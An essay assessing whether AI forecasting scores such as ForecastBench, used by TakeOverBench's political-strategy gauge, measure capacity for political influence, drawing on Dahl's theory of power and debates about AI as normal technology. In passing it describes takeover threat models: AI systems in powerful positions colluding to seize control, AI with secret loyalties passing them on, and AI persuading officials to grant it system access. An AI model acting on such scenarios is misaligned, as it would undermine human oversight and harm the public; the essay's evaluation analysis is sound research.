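# Does forecasting accuracy measure an AI system's capacity for political influence?

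## The claim that forecasting scores reveal political capability

AI developers and outside researchers test new models for dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could do great harm if someone misused the model or if the model acted against its developers' intentions. Examples include breaking into computer systems, designing weapons, and political skill. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that exclusive access to advanced AI would give a small group new cognitive resources for political strategy and propaganda. Political skill is hard to test because simulating a country realistically is much harder than building a practice network for a model to break into. Some evaluators have therefore turned to testing how well a model predicts world events, which is easy to score.

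The claim goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which lists "political strategy" as one of nine dangerous capabilities. The paper defines it as the ability to do the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, not only on a small scale but in scenarios with many actors and a rich social context. It does not define social modelling, but the term presumably means working out what other people want, believe and are likely to do. As an example of the capability, the paper says that the model can score highly in forecasting competitions on questions about global affairs or political negotiations.

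Forecasting is a minor example in the original paper. It appears in a table column headed "Could include", and persuasion, deception and long-horizon planning each have separate rows. The table doesn't make a forecasting score the test of political strategy, but the paper does explain why someone might want it to be. Shevlane and colleagues list a quantitative score among the desirable qualities of an evaluation, because it lets researchers follow progress towards a danger threshold, though they add that this "will not always be practical". Forecasting is the only item in the political-strategy row that has a numerical score.

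### How the example became a gauge

In January 2026 two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how far AI has come towards being able to take control from humans. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory tries to inform public debate about threats to humanity's survival. The two organisations went through dozens of public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and matched the ones they thought most rigorous and relevant to the capabilities in the 2023 table. For political strategy they chose ForecastBench, a continuously updated test by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI forecasts with those of top human forecasters.

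TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page acknowledges that ForecastBench, the benchmark it uses, "does not directly measure political strategy". It defends the choice on the grounds that forecasting is a fundamental component of strategic planning and that the field offers few alternatives, which makes ForecastBench "the most suitable available option". The only alternative it discusses is Welfare Diplomacy, a test based on the board game Diplomacy, which it does not use because nobody knows how closely play in such a game corresponds to real political decisions.

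The worry that games differ from real politics is reasonable, but it applies to ForecastBench too. Its questions concern the real world, but answering them involves no political decisions. Diplomacy takes place in a simplified world, but players have to make moves that other players respond to. It isn't clear which departure from real politics matters more, so "most suitable" seems to be a judgement about convenience as much as relevance.

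The website's gauge also covers a wider range of questions than the table intended. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind questions about global affairs and political negotiations, but the gauge uses ForecastBench's overall score, which covers share prices and swimming records as well as wars. ForecastBench's makers never offered it as a political test. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger say they measure forecasting because it exercises many reasoning skills at once, it has practical value, and models cannot cheat by memorising the answers, which do not exist yet. They call it "a valuable proxy for general intelligence", meaning something easier to measure that stands in for what researchers want to know. TakeOverBench's makers use the same scores as a proxy for political capability, which is narrower than general intelligence.

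TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page has separate gauges for persuasion and long-horizon planning, so a defender could argue that this gauge does not have to capture everything political. That helps somewhat, but none of the nine gauges measures deception, and the definition of political strategy includes planning among many actors, which a list of probabilities does not contain.

The gauge's percentages are easy to misread because they are relative, with the worst forecaster in the dataset at 0% and the best at 100%. On 3 April 2026 the highest AI score was 23%, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had 22% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 21%. The site noted that the top figure had not been updated for seven months. That figure is now out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters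 on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from its top human forecasters.

GPT-5's figure of 23% gives its position between two other forecasters. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 got 23% of the questions right or has 23% of the skill a politician needs. If a forecaster better than the current best joined the dataset, every other score above 0% would fall, even if no forecasts changed. A forecaster at 0% can still have some skill. An early version of GPT-4 sits at 0% on TakeOverBench, but Bastani and colleagues report an error score for GPT-4 of about half what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

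ForecastBench results can look very different depending on how they are converted to percentages. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has 21% on TakeOverBench. Bastani and colleagues calculate that the same model achieves 60% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, compared with 68% for the top humans. The Forecasting Research Institute has since adopted a third scale, described by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, where always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. GPT-4.5's published error score converts to about 68% on that scale. Someone who sees only the 21% might think AI forecasting is still at a very early stage.

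### What a forecasting score records

All these scales are based on forecasting questions, which ask for the probability of a future event in terms precise enough that everyone can later agree whether it happened. For example, Bastani and colleagues quote a question that asks whether hostilities between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between two given dates. "Will relations between India and Pakistan get worse?" would be too vague.

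The usual measure of forecasting error is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a yes-or-no question as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

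Take three political questions whose answers are now known, and two imaginary forecasters who answered them beforehand.

| Question | What happened | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Vladimir Putin be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Will Bashar al-Assad lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
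| Will the United Kingdom vote in June 2016 to leave the European Union? | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 45% | 0.30 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.17** | | **0.13** |

Forecaster A came closer on two of the three questions but still has the worse score. Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight, so A's confident wrong forecast on the British referendum outweighs its advantage on the other two questions. Both forecasters did better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck, and tournaments use hundreds.

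The squared error is also popular with researchers because it rewards honest reporting. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. Her expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 when she reports 70% and rises to 0.30 when she exaggerates to 100%. The second term, which she cannot control, is largest when *p* is near 50%, so a raw score depends on how hard the questions were. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty for this reason.

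A low Brier score requires calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell one case from another. If incumbents win 60% of elections, someone who answers 60% for every incumbent will be well calibrated but will never identify which ones are likely to lose. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts on both calibration and discrimination in a study of their predictions that ran for almost twenty years. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score rewards both abilities, so the score alone doesn't show which of them a forecaster has.

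A superforecaster is someone researchers have selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments on world events. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a series of tournaments run for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, the project gave the title to the best 2% of its forecasters (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

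### The inference in four premises

TakeOverBench does not spell out why a Brier score would reveal political capability. Political capability here means the skills an actor could use to gain and exercise influence, as distinct from the office, money or access it has. A full version of the argument seems to need four premises.

1. The score measures skill at foreseeing political events.
2. An actor needs that skill in order to gain and exercise political influence.
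3. More of the skill brings more influence.
4. Whatever link exists between forecasting skill and influence in humans also holds for AI systems.

Whether the argument works depends on validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a given thing. Validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score, so ForecastBench could be a valid measure of forecasting accuracy but a poor measure of political capability.

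Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for valid evaluations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code from July 2025 for the developers of the most advanced models, commits the companies that sign it to evaluations with internal and external validity. It also lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" as one possible source of large-scale risk, separately from the capabilities to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The code does not equate forecasting with political skill, but a company that offered a forecasting score as its evidence on political risk would have to defend something like the four premises.

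The first premise has good support for humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* recounts how the Good Judgment Project picked out its top 60 participants. If they had just been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. But Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, so political forecasting is a skill that tournaments can detect.

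It is less clear that a good forecast from an AI system reflects the same skill. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* proposes prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as a possible test of political reasoning, and its author built an AI agent to trade on them. In a set of elections, the agent gave a probability of 52.9%, but it wrote that the elections had already taken place and the Republicans had won. Since 52.9% is a reasonable forecast for a close race, a scorer who saw only the number would have had no reason to question it.

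The second premise has the most intuitive appeal, because anyone who wants to change what other people do has to anticipate how they will respond. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, include predicting how a lie will affect a person in their entry on deception. But that means predicting the consequences of one's own act, whereas tournament questions mostly concern what will happen regardless of what the forecaster does.

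An actor may also need forecasts without needing the skill to make them. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. Forecasts are easy to obtain because prediction market prices are public, so a politically gifted AI system with mediocre forecasting ability could look them up.

The third premise is a much stronger claim than the second, though the two are easy to confuse. A modern head of government generally needs to be able to read, but nobody would rank politicians by reading speed. Forecasting may be similar. Gross misjudgements ruin a strategist, but beyond some level of competence, success could depend on allies, timing, money or charm. Alternatively, small advantages in foresight could compound over a long contest, as they do for investors. Both accounts are plausible, and we can't tell from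 a forecasting score which is right.

The fourth premise matters because nearly everything known about skilled forecasters comes from people, whose abilities are often correlated. Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters had more political knowledge, scored higher on intelligence tests, were more competitive and were more willing to change their minds. Several of those traits would also help in politics. If good forecasters were influential, those traits might be the reason, and an AI system could forecast accurately without having the other traits.

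TakeOverBench's own figures suggest one way that might happen. For many of the models, the site gives results both with and without access to the crowd forecast, which is the price on a prediction market or the pooled estimate on a forecasting platform. OpenAI's o3 scores 20% with the crowd forecast and 8% without it, while GPT-4.5 falls from 21% to 6%. Much of the apparent skill of these models therefore depended on information that human forecasters had already put together. The fourth premise could also fail in the opposite direction. An AI system that talks to millions of people might turn modest foresight into more influence than any human superforecaster has had.

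### Illustration, requirement and scale

How many of these premises an evaluator needs depends on how they use the score. Shevlane and colleagues use it as an illustration. A model that predicts the course of a negotiation may well be doing some social modelling, and mentioning this helps readers picture the capability. This use requires only that the first premise is roughly true and that foresight is relevant to politics, not that all good forecasters are good strategists.

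A forecasting score can also serve as a measure of a necessary condition for political influence, which is how TakeOverBench treats the capability behind its gauge. Its page *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* lists political strategy as one of three capabilities for a scenario in which AI systems in powerful positions collude to take control. The page claims that such takeovers "become possible" once AI systems have the listed capabilities. If influence does require forecasting skill, a very low score is reassuring, while a high score shows only that one obstacle has been removed. But a low score is not reassuring if the model can get forecasts from another source. An evaluator who relaxes in that case makes the mistake that Shevlane and colleagues call overtrust, in which faith in test results leads a developer to release a risky model.

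The most demanding use of forecasting scores is as a scale, on which a higher score means more political capability. The site's main chart can easily be read this way, because it plots political strategy beside the other capabilities, fits S-shaped curves to the record scores and extends them into the future. The projection makes sense as a forecast of ForecastBench results, but using it to forecast political capability requires all four premises. The third must also hold in a strong form, with equal steps in accuracy corresponding to roughly equal steps in political capability.

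The site's makers do not claim to know what score would be dangerous. When a reader asked whether 100% meant a takeover, Otto (2026), who announced the site in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, answered "Not really" and explained that nobody knows at what level of capability a takeover could occur. This caution about the threshold is sensible, but it doesn't address whether forecasting accuracy is the right scale. If superforecasters are the best forecasters in the site's dataset, a model that matched them would raise the political-strategy gauge from 23% to nearly 100%, even if its ability to influence anyone had not changed.

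## What political influence is and what the capacity for it requires

Many accounts of political influence start from *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 article by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl's idea is that A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but this doesn't show that he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn off a road it would normally continue along does have power over the drivers. Dahl uses power, influence and control interchangeably. Political influence here means changing what other political actors do, decide or believe, which adds beliefs to Dahl's definition but keeps his comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

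Dahl expresses that comparison as a number. If *w* is something A might do and *x* is B's response, the amount of A's power is

*M* = P(*x* | A does *w*) − P(*x* | A does not do *w*).

If the US Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television and a 10% chance when he doesn't, then *M*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.3. A lecturer who threatens to fail a student unless he reads a certain book over the holidays might raise the chance that he reads it from 1% to 99%, which makes *M* 0.98. In the street corner example the two probabilities are the same, so *M* is zero. *M* is negative when a request makes the act less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

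Someone who forecasts the Senate vote needs only one probability, the overall chance that taxes will rise. Influence is the difference between two probabilities, and forecasts can be accurate whether that difference is large, small or zero. Dahl on his street corner could predict the drivers perfectly without influencing them. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses another definition from the same period, in which power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes. Forecasting is not enough by that definition too, because a forecaster can narrow her expectations without restricting what might happen.

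### The senator who guesses right

Dahl came across the case of a perfect forecaster while trying to measure influence. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. No systematic record of that activity existed, so they used each senator's vote as a stand-in for what he had done beforehand.

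Dahl saw that this proxy could give a high score to a senator with no influence. Suppose a senator never takes a position in advance, guesses which way the majority will go, and votes with it. If his guesses are always right, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. On a simple version of the measure he scores 1, the maximum, although he has not changed anyone's vote. Dahl calls him a chameleon and remarks that the Senate has power over him.

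The remedy is to observe what senators do before the vote and count the chameleon as having done nothing. A Brier score can't be corrected this way because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome. Evaluators who used it to measure political capability would give the chameleon the highest rating, for the same reason that Dahl's ranking did.

The ranking also gives reason to doubt any single measure of influence. Senator Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but landed in the second-lowest group on tax and economic policy. Dahl points out that actors differ in which responses they can bring about, in how many people, and by how much, and he finds no valid way to combine the three into one scale. For example, he could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying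 the legal limit. To say which of them had more power, someone would first have to decide how to compare exam attendance with obeying parking limits.

### Influence without a vote, and ability without use

Dahl's critics thought he and his colleagues looked for power in too few places. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face, the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. A large employer has this kind of power if its hostility deters a town council from ever discussing air pollution. The sociologist Steven Lukes added a third form in 1974. He argued that the most effective use of power may be to shape what people want, so that they never develop a grievance.

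Lukes's case fits poorly with an older definition by the sociologist Max Weber, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes. Weber defined power as the chance that people have of realising their will even if others resist, but people who have come to want what a ruler wants don't resist. Dahl's formula fits better, because shaping people's wants changes what they are likely to do, and keeping a pollution law off the agenda lowers its chance of passing. The main difficulty is observing such influence, since a researcher who counts votes will miss the bills that nobody introduced. Forecasting tournaments probably miss it too, because questions with a checkable outcome tend to concern decisions that are already on the agenda.

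The philosopher Peter Morriss's 1987 account of power is the most useful addition for testing AI systems. He argued that power is an ability, which people can have without using, and warned against confusing it with the resources that make it possible. He also distinguished ability from "ableness", which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. For example, a poor person has the same ability to chew caviar as a rich person, but lacks the ableness because they have no caviar.

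Developers who test a model before release are asking about its ability in Morriss's sense. The model has not influenced anyone yet, and it may have no bank account, contacts or internet access. Those facts describe its ableness today, but they are weak evidence of what it could do if a government ministry installed it next year.

### Separating skill from position

Dahl distinguishes the base of an actor's power from the means. The base is everything the actor could exploit, and it has no effect until the actor uses it. A US president's base includes the jobs he can hand out, his veto, his popularity with voters and his charm. The means are the ways of using it, such as promising a job or threatening a veto.

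A well-known list of bases comes from the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who named five in 1959:

- reward, when A can give B something B wants
- coercion, when A can punish B
- legitimacy, when B accepts that A has a right to give orders
- reference, when B likes or identifies with A
- expertise, when B believes that A knows more.

Reward, coercion and legitimacy usually come with money, force or office. Reference and expertise depend on B's opinion of A, not only on A's own qualities. A brilliant forecaster whom nobody has heard of therefore has knowledge but no expert power, though they might gain it by building a reputation.

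Skill and position are hard to separate in practice. Dahl gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate. If there is a 60% chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support federal aid for schools, Johnson's full backing might raise it to 80%, whereas nothing Dahl does would change it. The 20-point increase reflects both Johnson's office and his talent for manoeuvre, and *M* does not separate their contributions. Dahl notes that comparing the efficiency of different means requires holding the bases constant.

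This suggests that political capability could, in principle, be measured by giving two actors the same office, money and access, then comparing how much each changes what other people do. Any difference would be due to skill. The test would need to be repeated in different positions, since someone who does well as a party leader may be very ineffective as an outsider.

The capacity for influence has roughly five parts, listed in the table below. The first four are the skills that make up political capability, and the last is position.

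| Part | What it involves | What a forecasting question could test |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the actors | Working out what people want, believe and are likely to do | A good deal, for example by asking whether a minister will resign by June |
| Choosing a plan | Comparing one's own options and preparing for the responses to each | Something, but only if the question asks what would follow from each option |
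| Persuading | Changing what someone believes or wants | Whether somebody else's campaign will succeed, not the ability to run one |
| Bargaining and forming coalitions | Making offers, keeping or breaking promises, holding allies together | Whether parties will reach a deal, not the ability to broker it |
| Holding resources or office | Having money, votes, soldiers or the right to give orders | Nothing about the forecaster's own position |

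Even on the questions in the top row, a good score doesn't establish social modelling. A forecaster can often do well without modelling anybody, just by noting how often ministers have resigned in the past and adjusting a little. A poor score is easier to interpret, provided the forecaster was trying.

The skills in the table overlap, since all the others involve modelling people. But a negotiator who has guessed what the other side will accept still has to think of an offer, make it at the right time and be believed, and a person could be excellent at the guessing but bad at everything else.

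### An ignored adviser and a ruler who foresees badly

In the spring of 1941 Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, warned Moscow that Germany was about to invade. Stalin, who commanded the largest army in the world, dismissed the warning, along with many others, and Germany invaded in June. Sorge's forecast was correct, but he could not get a single division moved, and Stalin kept command of the army despite misjudging the threat.

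By Dahl's measure, Sorge's warning had little or no influence on Stalin, because Stalin seems to have acted much as he would have without it. It is harder to say whether Sorge lacked political capability. An adviser may fail because she has no access to the ruler, because the ruler would not listen to anybody, or because she argues badly, and only the last is a lack of skill. The definition of capability given above accounts for this, since it is based on how she would do in various positions, not how she did in one. But the case shows that influence cannot be inferred directly from foresight. An adviser could foresee everything, including the effect of anything she might say, and still be powerless if nothing she could say would work.

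The reverse inference, from achievements to capability, also fails. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, rejects defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, because by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person in history. Similarly, if evaluators infer political capability from what an actor achieves, they will credit the actor with the skills of everyone who obeys it.

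Stalin's influence came from skill as well as position, however. He rose through the Communist Party partly by placing allies in key posts, which takes a good sense of what people want. A hereditary monarch who inherits an army along with the crown has influence through position alone. His influence is large because his orders change what thousands of people do, but his capability may be negligible, since people would obey an ordinary person on the same throne just as well. He may eventually lose the throne through poor foresight, but until then poor foresight needn't reduce his influence.

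### An AI strategist with no standing of its own

The most important case for AI evaluation combines the adviser's skills with the ruler's position. Forethought considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that a developer could run in millions of copies. Such a system might hold no office and own nothing, but a general or head of state with exclusive use of it would supply the office and resources it lacked.

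Dahl describes a company whose senior staff comply whenever the president announces a policy. But the head of the sales department proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Someone who looked only at who gives the orders would miss the sales head's influence. An AI strategist could be in the same position, influencing one person who influences many.

An evaluator needs to measure two separate effects: how far the AI changes what the ruler does, and how far its help changes what the ruler can achieve. Suppose a general's coup would have a 5% chance of success without the AI and a 25% chance with it. The extra 20 points come from the advice and the general's position together, since the same advice would probably add nothing to a shopkeeper's chances. To isolate the AI's contribution, the evaluator would have to compare the same person's prospects with and without it.

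Whether this influence belongs to the AI or to the general depends on the definition. Weber's refers to people realising their own will, so the influence would be the general's if the plan to seize power was his. Dahl's measure does not depend on what the influencer intends, so a system with no aims could still score highly. Dahl restricted his definition to relations among people, though, so applying it to an AI system is an extension. Dahl's approach still seems better for assessing danger, because a successful coup would be just as bad whether or not the AI wanted it.

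Forecasting skill would plausibly help with some of this. A plotter needs to know which officers will follow an illegal order, and Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But Forethought is concerned about more than strategic advice. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their consent. Forethought also describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the public while advancing a small group's interests and might pass those loyalties on to the systems they help build.

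A robot soldier that obeys unlawful orders can contribute to a coup without being good at predicting elections, because it replaces a person who might have refused. A low forecasting score should therefore not reassure anyone worried about loyal AI workforces. A model's score is also the same whether one general or the whole population can use it, but the advantage it gives the general is likely to be much larger if his opponents have nothing comparable.

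### Power, intelligence and two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that debates about AI pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that human power has grown enormously since prehistoric times through knowledge and tools, with little change in human biology. Their definition of power is broader than Dahl's, since a farmer who drains a marsh modifies his environment without changing what anyone else does.

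Kapoor and Narayanan argue that growing capabilities might give AI systems more power, and that more power might lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but want to prevent this from giving AI systems more power, using methods such as monitoring, audits and strict limits on what a system can access. In French and Raven's terms, they would let AI systems become skilled but deny them most of the bases of power. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

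Kapoor and Narayanan also think that few important tasks are like chess, where computers far outperform humans because the game rewards very fast calculation. They think trained humans in many areas are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly a matter of chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, in two of these areas: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

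Kapoor and Narayanan consider the self-interest condition important. In one evaluation they criticise, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. They doubt that such results show whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They admit that their own predictions are imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or impatience.

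The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group that published the AI 2027 scenario of a rapid rise in superhuman AI. It defends the concept of intelligence by comparing it with size. It may be hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The group accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but asks why the best humans should mark the limit. Someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, someone in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. This is a good objection to any fixed limit, though AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement.

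Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their guide that they had never meant a fixed number. Better polling reduces the error, for example, and human ability includes the use of new tools, including AI. A later essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that this makes the claim almost true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in humans who use AI. The objection is fair, but the claim would fail even on Kapoor and Narayanan's terms if human forecasters stopped adding anything to what AI systems produced by themselves. The same essay describes this happening in chess, where teams of humans and computers were once thought to play better than computers alone, until the human partner became useless in around 2013.

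*AI is Not Normal Technology* also claims, more directly, that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. Its evidence is that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they hire the cleverest. That seems right, but it supports much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case, because hiring them takes money and authority, which Kapoor and Narayanan propose to withhold from AI systems.

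The essay says both predictions are "already being falsified". For forecasting, it cites a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported parity in July 2026, about a year earlier than projected, but parity is not the same as meaningfully outperforming trained teams. For persuasion, the essay cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued humans in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. Little is at stake for the loser of a debate, so the result doesn't settle what Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. The essay also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which are far more serious but involve no comparison with human persuaders.

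If both predictions failed and AI systems could forecast far better than the best human teams, Kapoor and Narayanan would have to give up one of their examples of a task where humans are near the limit. But the systems would not necessarily have any power, even in the broad sense of modifying their environment. A system can forecast excellently and still have an *M* of zero, as the chameleon example shows. Whether capability led to power would still depend on who gave the systems access to what.

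Unlike forecasting, persuading people to act against their own interests is itself a form of influence, because it gets them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. An AI that did this better than any trained human would demonstrate influence, though only over the people it talked to and the acts in the test. It might also be able to acquire the bases it lacked, for instance by convincing an official to give it access to a government's systems. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this when they write that AI will be much easier to control if superhuman persuasion proves "an unfounded concern". They don't say the same about superhuman forecasting, which would give a system a comparable route to power only if somebody chose to act on its forecasts.

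## What the scores of AI forecasters measure

Two public tests provide evidence about Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than trained human teams. One is ForecastBench, which TakeOverBench uses for its political-strategy gauge. The other is a series of contests between AI bots and professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In both, the best AI systems now come close to the best humans, but the scores depend a lot on which questions the forecasters answer and what information they have.

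### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Bastani and colleagues describe the current version, in which each set has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from four platforms where people make forecasts: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One market question from September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

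Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five databases. ACLED counts protests, riots and armed clashes around the world, and FRED holds US economic statistics. DBnomics, Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia supply data such as temperatures at French weather stations, share prices and chess ratings. A typical ACLED question asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its monthly average over the past year. Forecasters give one probability for a market question but up to eight for a dataset question, each for a different date from a week to ten years ahead.

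Each dataset question comes with a recent figure, such as a player's current chess rating. Market questions come with the crowd forecast from the day the Institute drew up the set, usually ten days before answers are due, except on the Baseline leaderboard, where models answer them without the crowd forecast or any tools. On the Tournament leaderboard, models get the crowd forecast, and developers can add web search, train the models further or combine several models. The comparisons with superforecasters use the Tournament leaderboard.

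The Institute adjusts the two kinds of question for difficulty in different ways. For a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the crowd's squared error on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the crowd gave 60% to an event that then happened, an error of 0.16, and a forecaster gave it 70%, an error of 0.09. Her adjusted score is −0.07, and a negative score means she was more accurate than the crowd. A forecaster who matches the crowd's number on that day scores zero on any market question, hard or easy.

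Dataset questions have no crowd forecast, so a statistical model uses all forecasters' errors to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. The model can compare forecasters who answered different questions if enough of them answered overlapping sets. The leaderboard then averages the scores in each half separately and weights the halves equally.

This correction matters because superforecasters have answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions drawn at random from 200. About halfway through, the participants could start reading and discussing one another's forecasts and reasons, and could answer more questions. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the median counts as the superforecasters' answer. Their Brier score was 0.096, against 0.121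 for the median of 500 members of the public. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the crowd forecasts, and no model without them did better than 0.136.

Every later comparison on ForecastBench compares new systems with the superforecasters' 2024 answers. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them indirectly, using models that came in between.

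### How much of the test is about politics

Karger and colleagues used a language model to sort their 2024 question bank into nine subjects. Of 6,402 usable questions, 335 (5%) concerned politics and governance and 3,353 (52%) concerned security and defence. These shares are a poor guide to the mix of subjects in the test, because nearly all the security questions come from one source, ACLED, and the software that builds the test takes equal numbers of questions from each source. Within a source, it aims for equal numbers from each subject.

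Applying those rules to the 2024 bank gives the rough estimates below. Politics is one of nine subjects on three of the market platforms and one of five on the fourth, and it doesn't appear in the databases.

| Subject | Share of market questions | Share of dataset questions | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and governance | 11–13% | 0% | about 6% |
| Security and defence | 11–13% | about 20% | about 16% |
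| Both | 22–27% | about 20% | about 22% |

Politics would make up most of the test only if the estimates were badly wrong. The estimates are uncertain because the mix of subjects may have changed since 2024, and because the smallest platform had only 19 questions, too few to fill an equal share.

About a fifth of the score concerns politics or conflict, and nearly half of that comes from ACLED questions, on which a forecaster can do well by extrapolating last year's counts. At most an eighth of the score comes from questions that might require thinking about what politicians or generals will do.

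A model could therefore be very bad at forecasting politics with little effect on its overall score. Imagine a model with a Brier score of 0.08 on everything except politics and governance, where it answers 50% every time and gets 0.25. If those questions had a weight of 6%, its overall score would be about 0.09. That is 0.01 worse, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

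### The parity claim and the objections to it

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, based on four submissions to the Tournament leaderboard. For each submission, it calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so none of the four gaps was statistically significant. This is weaker than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too little data would also find no significant difference.

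Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and sets the final probability. In July it also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgement, whereas looking up a lot of figures helps with dataset questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions were already ahead of the superforecasters.

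The Institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical link to them gets less reliable with time. It adds that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked "largely alone", although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. The forecasts were indeed fixed, since participants could not revise them in the following months as news came in. But "largely alone" is overstated, because participants spent roughly half of the nine days in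 a group stage.

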